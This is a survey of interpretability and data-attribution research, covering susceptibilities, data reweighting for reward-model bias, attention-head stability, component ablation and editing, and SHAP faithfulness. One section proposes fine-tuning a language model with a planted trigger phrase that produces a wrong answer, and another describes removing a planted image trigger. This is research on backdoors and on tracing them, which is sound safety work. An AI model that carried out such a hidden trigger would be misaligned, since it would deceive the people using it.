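Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They drew 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections, which included program code, patents and emails. They measured how each head responded to each token, which produced a matrix of data by components, and then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in the matrix.

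The dominant pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it divided the heads into two groups. One group consisted of the two induction heads and the three earlier heads that supply them with information, exactly the circuit that previous ablation work had identified. In the data, this pattern contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The same circuit stood out in all four training runs examined.

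Recovering a known circuit this way is good evidence that the matrix reflects real structure. But it took prior knowledge to recognise the circuit in a pattern that accounted for less than 2% of the variation. In an unfamiliar model, it would be harder to tell which minor patterns deserve attention. Baker and colleagues don't expect principal component analysis alone to be enough for larger models, and they say the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

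Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) also considered parts of the input in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer on 16-by-16 grids in which occupied squares always form a connected path from bottom to top. Some squares are critical, meaning that the path can't exist unless they are occupied. The share of the susceptibility that came from the loss on critical squares suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from sparser grids. Retraining confirmed this. The model was quicker to learn to produce paths when the data was weighted towards sparse grids, and slower when it was weighted towards dense ones. The total susceptibility had not shown this, because squares that didn't affect the path dominated the loss.

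Hitchcock and colleagues also trained a transformer to simulate colliding particles. As it learned to handle collisions, its attention heads' susceptibility to collision forces changed sign, while the whole model's susceptibility stayed flat. The grid experiment split the response by parts of the input and the particle experiment singled out a component, but neither did both. The grid experiment also kept every square in the input and only chose which squares' losses to count.

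### Choosing data by inverting the matrix

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation to find training data that would produce a desired change inside a model. If $dh$ lists small changes in the weights of the data and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the component measures, then

$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the target, as long as the response stays linear.

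They first targeted the induction circuit in the same small model. They multiplied the training weight of the tokens most closely tied to it by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a multiplier of 4, they formed earlier, and a model often had three instead of the usual one or two. The result matches the prediction, but it doesn't show that the matrix was needed, because Şahin and colleagues suppressed most induction heads just by excluding copyable tokens.

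A harder test, in which the right data to add was less obvious, used strings of brackets. A transformer had to decide whether a string was correctly nested, but the training set left out strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A model could therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the second rule gives the wrong answer on the omitted strings.

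Wang and Murfet measured the whole model's susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule. They used these measurements to design two kinds of extra training strings, each meant to make one of the rules harder to maintain. They then trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended to hinder | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Neither rule | 31.0% |
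| With "almost nested" strings | Checking the nesting | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings | Counting the brackets | 49.7% |

Both changes moved accuracy in the intended direction, but the "almost equal" strings didn't work as planned. Wang and Murfet had expected them to make the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains its parameters. Instead, the strings made both solutions less complex, especially the nesting solution. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation. Checking only the final accuracy would not have revealed that the prediction about complexity was wrong.

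### A trial on reward models

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use those scores to train language models. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and it often gives higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers regardless of their quality.

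They measured this bias with RM-Bench, a test with three levels of difficulty. The longer or more formatted answer is the better one in easy comparisons and the worse one in hard comparisons. The matrix recorded how the loss at each level responded to each of 74,508 training pairs. The target was a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on hard ones. A second version set separate targets for five types of prompt, making 15 targets in all. The table shows average accuracy over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

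| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points and accuracy on easy ones fell by 14.0. A model that stops relying on style should lose some of its advantage on easy comparisons, so part of the fall is expected. But accuracy fell by 44.1 points on easy comparisons for safety-related prompts that deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this larger fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a much longer answer. The reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Setting their weights back to 1 and retraining reduced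 the fall to 13.3 points, without reducing the gain on hard comparisons.

This is a good demonstration of data attribution because retraining confirmed the diagnosis. The same data weights also raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points in a smaller model of the same family and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. Calculating the matrix took about 2,000 GPU hours. An existing method that suppresses formatting features while the model runs has improved other reward models by up to 13.2 points without retraining.

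The changes were too large for the linear theory to predict their size. Wang and colleagues say that the theory predicts only the direction of the change at this strength, and that its usefulness there is an empirical finding. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these they swapped the better and worse answers. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The matrix contained benchmark losses rather than measures of components, so the trial doesn't show whether the method can target a particular part of a large model.

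### Would the same model respond the same way twice?

A susceptibility estimate uses samples around one trained model, so it doesn't show how much the response would vary across several continuations of training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) measures that variation in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition.

Truong took 114 saved states from 20 training runs and continued each one three times with different batches of data. Each continuation had two branches, identical except that one had three times the usual weight decay for 200 steps. Truong measured the response as the difference in test loss between the branches. After 500 steps, differences between saved states accounted for 93% of the relevant variance, and differences between continuations of the same state accounted for 7%. The saved states' share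 fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000.

A response can therefore be highly repeatable soon after a change and much less so later. Truong also looked for internal measurements that would identify states in different runs that respond alike. Fifteen measurements of weights, activations and gradients helped predict how responses varied within a run. They also seemed to improve matching between runs by 16%. But shuffling the part of these measurements that wasn't explained by ordinary measures, such as the loss, gave at least as large an improvement 30% of the time.

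The experiment changed the optimiser rather than the data and used one small task, so it doesn't refute the work on susceptibilities. In that work, some predicted effects also recurred across seeds in retrained models. But those tests checked only a few chosen changes to the data, leaving most entries of the matrix untested. A direct check would shift the data slightly in several directions, retrain with several seeds, and compare the measured change in each component with its susceptibility.

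### Obstacles to a three-way predictor

Removing training data means retraining the model, after which a component's role may have moved to another component or disappeared. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention heads attending to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training across random seeds, but often in different places in the model.

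*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measured how well attention heads can be matched between separately trained copies of a model. The researchers trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 model designs, with different starting values. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy, then averaged the similarity over copies to measure the head's stability. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in their layer, so the heads most worth studying may be the hardest to match.

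Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay separately, made the heads considerably more stable. The running total to which the heads add their outputs was more stable than the heads themselves, so its directions may be better units for comparing models. Two heads with closely matching attention may still have different effects, because attention shows where they read from but not what they pass on. Bali and colleagues also let several heads match the same head in the other copy, so a high average doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence.

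A joint removal rule must also specify when a component is removed, because a mask entry of 0 could mean removal during fine-tuning or only during text generation. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) zeroed four internal features linked to an unwanted behaviour. Zeroing them only during text generation left the behaviour's rate at 88%, but fine-tuning the model with the features held at zero reduced it to 0%. Fine-tuning also changes other weights, so the two procedures measure different counterfactuals.

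Each data mask also needs its own training run. A researcher can test thousands of combinations of heads and phrases on the resulting model with little compute, but all of those measurements share the noise from that one training run, so they can't make up for having too few data masks.

The number of terms grows quickly as well. For 100 groups of training examples, the 144 heads of GPT-2-small and 50 sentences, a predictor has 294 single scores, 26,600 terms for pairs that mix two kinds and 720,000 for triples that mix all three. Sparse methods could reduce the number of measurements if most of these terms are close to zero. But methods such as SPEX need thousands of freely chosen masks, which is impractical for training data.

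### A proposal for a small experiment

The following design is a proposal with no published results. It avoids much of the matching problem by fine-tuning every model from the same pretrained one, so most heads should keep their roles. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) is a precedent for changing the data this way. It fine-tuned models on 64,000 examples in a fixed order and compared deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same 1,600 of them.

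The proposed experiment would use a billion-parameter language model, about 10,000 training conversations and 20 units:

- **Data:** six groups of conversations. One teaches the model to give a particular wrong answer after a trigger phrase, and the others are ordinary.
- **Components:** eight sets of attention heads. Researchers would choose four by attribution on a separate fine-tuned model and draw four at random, with the same number of heads in each set.
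- **Inputs:** six phrases in a prompt, including the trigger and a harmless phrase of the same length.

Six groups allow 64 data masks. Training two seeds for each mask would take 128 runs, or about 512 processor-hours, based on the four hours per run that Jiao and colleagues report for a model of this size. Researchers would then measure 200 random combinations of heads and phrases on each model, removing heads only after training. They would use the logit of the wrong answer as the output function, because a saturated probability could create false interactions.

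Researchers would fit three predictors to the results. The simplest would have a score for each of the 20 units. The next would add terms for all 190 pairs, and the last would also add terms for the 288 triples that contain one unit of each kind. A penalty would keep most of the added terms at zero. For testing, the researchers would withhold every measurement from 16 of the data masks. If they withheld random measurements instead, the same trained models would appear in both the fit and the test, and the predictors could score well by reproducing training noise.

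Several controls would help to rule out false cross terms:

- The group that teaches the triggered answer should have a large cross term with the trigger. If it doesn't, the experiment can't detect even an interaction that the researchers planted.
- For a fact the model knew before fine-tuning, terms involving the training data should be small.
- Shuffling the data masks among the trained models and refitting should remove any real benefit from terms that involve data.
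- Repeating the measurements with mean ablation in place of zero ablation, and placeholder text in place of deletion, would show which terms depend on the removal rule.
- Comparing each head's attention pattern across the fine-tuned models would show whether its role had moved.

If the added terms don't reduce the error on the withheld data masks, separate attributions are probably good enough for this behaviour. If a set of heads has a large three-way term with the trigger and the conversations that taught it, researchers could test the result directly by training new models with fresh seeds and without those conversations, then removing the heads and checking whether the output falls any further. Even a clear result would apply only to a behaviour planted by fine-tuning, which is probably easier to trace than one that developed gradually during pretraining.

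## Does predicting an output amount to explaining it?

If such an experiment produced a predictor that was right about every combination of training groups, attention heads and phrases, an engineer could use it to find which removals would stop the wrong answer. The engineer still couldn't learn from the scores what the heads compute, or how training on the conversations led them to compute it.

The argument for still calling this an explanation starts with the idea behind component attribution, that someone who understands how components produce an output should be able to predict what happens without some of them. Correct predictions also make deliberate changes possible. An engineer who can predict the effect of removing a set of filters can look for a set whose removal has a desired effect.

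### Editing a model with attribution scores

Shah and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with a procedure called COAR-Edit. An edit zeroes a few components and involves no further training. The user supplies target examples, whose outputs should change, and reference examples, whose outputs should stay the same. COAR scores every component on every example, and component $i$ then gets the value

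$\tau_i = \dfrac{\bar w_i^{T} - \bar w_i^{R}}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_R^2/n_R}}$

Here $\bar w_i^{T}$ and $\bar w_i^{R}$ are the component's average scores on the target and reference examples, $s_T$ and $s_R$ are the standard deviations of those scores, and $n_T$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of examples. This is the two-sample t-test statistic. The user zeroes the $k$ components with the most negative values to raise the target outputs, or the $k$ with the most positive values to lower them.

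Suppose a filter's scores average −0.30 on 10 target pictures (standard deviation 0.20) and 0.02 on 50 reference pictures (standard deviation 0.10). Its value is −4.9, so the filter is a good candidate for removal. A filter that averages −0.30 on both sets gets 0, because removing it should raise every picture's margin by about the same amount.

| Aim | Components zeroed | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere |
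|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one ImageNet error | 3 of 22,720 | Label changes from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen", which is right | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | Accuracy falls from 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy about the same |
| Recognise waterbirds photographed on land | 210 of 22,720 | Accuracy rises from 64% to 83% | Average accuracy no lower |
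| Classify blond men correctly in portraits | 26 of 22,720 | Accuracy rises from 47% to 85% | Test accuracy falls by 5% |
| Disable a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rises from 37% to 84% | Accuracy on other pictures changes by 1% at most |
| Resist misleading text in pictures | 300 of 82,944 | Accuracy rises from 51% to 89% with synthetic text and from 54% to 86% with real text | Accuracy on pictures without the text holds |

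The bird and portrait classifiers did badly on groups that were rare in their training data. For the trigger experiment, Shah and colleagues put a small blue square on half the training pictures of airplanes, so the network learned to label anything with a blue square as an airplane. The last experiment used a CLIP model, which labels pictures by matching them with text. Adding a word such as "taxi" to a picture of a household object could change the model's answer.

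A stable average can hide changes to individual pictures. After the ballpoint-pen edit, the pictures whose margins rose or fell most also showed pen-like objects, so the edit seems to have changed how the network treats a kind of object, not just one picture. The portrait edit made even the average worse, and someone who cared mainly about overall accuracy might reject it.

The edits worked on pictures that were not used to choose them, and the typographic edit carried over from synthetic text to real text. This is good evidence that COAR ranked the components usefully, but weaker evidence that it predicted the size of their effects, because Shah and colleagues used a validation set to decide how many components to zero in the portrait, bird and typographic experiments. Pruning prompts with AT2 and attention heads with ProxySPEX also involved using a predictor to find units that a model does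 better without.

Attribution has been less reliable as a guide to other kinds of edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to look for the layers where language models store facts, then rewrote weights in various layers to change those facts. Causal tracing adds noise to a prompt and restores some of the original activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in the edit's success.

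*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that how well tracing predicts where edits will work depends on the model. In LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, tracing results and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, a model of the same type, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified.

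Shah and colleagues take their results as evidence that localising a behaviour helps with editing it. A narrower conclusion fits all of this evidence, which is that attribution helps with editing when it predicts the effect of the kind of change the edit makes. COAR predicts the effect of zeroing filters, which is how COAR-Edit changes a model. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring an activation, which is not a prediction of what rewriting a weight will do.

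Shah and colleagues say zeroing is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and later methods also make finer changes. *Steer2Edit* (2026) strengthens some attention heads and neurons and weakens others. Its edits for safety and truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads. Making a model's reasoning more efficient required changes spread across many neurons, so a short list of important components would have been a poor guide to that edit.

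### Two mechanisms with the same ablation table

An engineer can edit a model this way without knowing what any component does. For example, two tiny networks might each have an input of 0 or 1 and two components, A and B. In the first network, a relay, A copies the input, B copies A, and the output is B. In the second, a conjunction, A and B both copy the input directly, and the output is 1 only if both are 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0.

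| Input | Intervention | Output of the relay | Output of the conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Ablate A | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ablate B | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | None, or any ablation | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 |

For input 1, the formula $v_A v_B$ correctly predicts the output of both networks under every ablation. No further ablation could distinguish the networks, because the table already contains every mask. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 does distinguish them, because B passes the change on in the relay but not in the conjunction. The difference matters in practice because, if A fails while the input is 1, setting B to 1 restores the relay's output but not the conjunction's.

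Even within a single network, accurate predictions may not reveal why a unit matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-0.6B which of two cities was a country's capital. For each of ten questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects and zeroed each of their 4,096 subsets. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted the results with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The pattern of effects also held for rephrased questions. Zeroing all 12 neurons reduced the margin of the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

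The additive predictor was right about every subset, but this does not show that the selected neurons help the model recall the capital. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other countries, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a roughly constant contribution to the margin. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

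Looking inside a network doesn't always show which mechanism it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They also intervened on the network's internal values to compare it with two different algorithms for XOR, and both matched perfectly.

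The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, so the choice between them may not matter much for prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found different circuits by varying reasonable choices in the analysis, but these were not interchangeable, so two users who picked different circuits could get different predictions.

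### What a mechanism adds, and how to test it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know the steps that lead from a removal to its result. Méloux and colleagues define a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm together with a map of where the network carries it out. For the relay, the explanation would be that A copies the input and B copies A.

An interchange intervention can test such an account. The researcher takes a component's value from one input, inserts it while the model processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The last row of the table is an example, since 1 is the value A takes when the input is 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends checking that intervening on the proposed components leaves other behaviours alone, and that people who have seen the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people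 who haven't.

A good account of a mechanism can predict the results of interventions that weren't used to produce it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) names components of a language model after the tokens they promote, which it reads from their weights. It then tests the names by multiplying a component's activation and rerunning the model. In 97% of cases, the edit affected the named tokens but not the other components' tokens. COAR, by comparison, predicts the results of ablations, but it needs the results of tens of thousands of other ablations to do so.

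But these are still predictions, and a proposed mechanism that yields none is hard to distinguish from a plausible story. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The AI equivalent is a plausible explanation of a network with random weights. The paper describes an experiment in which simple classifiers are trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. They do much better than guessing, but a statistical test cannot distinguish them, at any layer, from classifiers trained on randomly initialised copies of BERT. Much of the information they use may therefore come from the words of the review and not from anything BERT learned.

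The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate model. Anyone who offers an explanation should state which interventions it is meant to predict and measure how often it is wrong. People who believe a network has one true algorithm can accept this, since they still need evidence that singles the algorithm out. Testing more kinds of intervention can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but can't increase it. In the table, both networks fit the ablation results, but setting A to 1 rules one out.

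A preference for simple explanations can't always identify the correct one. Suppose components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The explanations "A alone" and "B alone" both reproduce the output and are equally simple, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 shows that "B alone" is wrong, and the same test on B rules out "A alone".

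The dispute is therefore more about what an explanation has to predict than whether it has to predict. An additive predictor that does well on random removals has passed a narrow test, which may be enough for someone who only wants to prune a network. This is one reason some researchers see little need to merge the attribution fields. Someone who wants to know whether a model will behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs needs more evidence, because the test didn't cover them.

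### Explaining a probe instead of the model

Scores can also accurately explain the wrong system. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, examined this problem in GPT-2-small. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent one layer's activations as 32,768 features. They trained probes to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's output.

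To see whether the same features mattered to GPT-2, they changed each one inside the model and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. The scores and the measurements therefore concern different functions, because the probe uses the features to classify the review, while GPT-2's later layers use them to predict text.

SHAP scores can be calculated exactly for a linear probe, so estimation error can't explain a mismatch between a feature's score and its effect on the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each of 116 fairly common features at the last token. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's average score and the size of its effect on GPT-2 was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for a probe with a hidden layer. The sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect for either probe. Comparing attribution methods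 would not have exposed the problem, because scores from SHAP and two gradient methods were much more strongly correlated with one another on the second probe, at between 0.42 and 0.80.

The failure to predict direction also has a simpler cause. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in a background sample. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly due to chance, and so is the sign of the score. The probe's response to an increase in a feature depends only on the weight. The weights did predict the direction of GPT-2's response, with a correlation of 0.41.

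Scores for individual sentences give a fairer comparison. Xie and Al-Moubayed zeroed features in 100 sentences and compared the effects on GPT-2 with the SHAP scores for the same sentences. Among features that were active in the sentence, the correlation between signed scores and signed effects averaged 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other probe. The correlations may be weak partly because the scores describe only the last token, while the ablations covered the whole sentence. The remaining weakness suggests that GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probes.

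Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, features whose activation had changed outranked randomly chosen ones 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. They suggest this is because a deletion causes small changes in many features. Another reason may be that the scores are for the edited sentence, in which the features for the deleted word are no longer active.

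### Necessary and sufficient causes

Even if the scores describe the right model and predict removals well, they may not show what kind of cause a unit is. A unit is necessary if the output would have been different without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the output regardless of the other units.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction between necessity and sufficiency with a model that outputs yes when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. Suppose all three features are 1. Changing $x_1$ to 0 changes the output to no, so $x_1$ is necessary. Changing only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ to 0 leaves the output at yes, because the total is still 0.5, but each becomes necessary once the other is 0. No single feature is sufficient, since even $x_1$ contributes only 0.4.

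Ablating a unit tests whether it is necessary, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* turns both tests into scores for a set of components and recommends comparing them with the scores for random sets of the same size. The necessity score is the share of the model's performance that is lost when the set is ablated, and the sufficiency score is the share that remains when everything outside the set is ablated.

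A regression on random masks combines necessity and sufficiency in one score. When two sentences of a prompt state the same fact, each is sufficient for the output and neither is necessary. In the conjunction, with an input of 1, A and B are each necessary and neither is sufficient. If the masks keep each unit half of the time, all four units score 0.5, and only the intercept differs, at 0.25 for the sentences and −0.25 for the conjunction. The scores alone don't show whether removing one unit would stop the output or leave it unchanged.

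High scores can be a poor guide to both properties. Mothilal and colleagues took classifiers for income and credit decisions and searched for input changes that would reverse a decision. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, when the search could change only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, it succeeded less than half of the time, and often less than 30% of the time. When it could change only features outside the top three, it succeeded almost every time. This comparison favours the lower-ranked features, because the search could change all 17 of them at once. But the search also succeeded almost every time when it had to keep a top-ranked feature fixed, so none of those features was close to sufficient for the original decision.

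A group of components can likewise change an answer even if not every member is needed. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads from the film to Simba and then to Scar, the correct answer. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was Simba, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Four of the 12 neurons were enough to produce this change.

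Across three models, copying all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two sets with no neuron in common was enough on its own, so no single neuron was indispensable. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs a new test.
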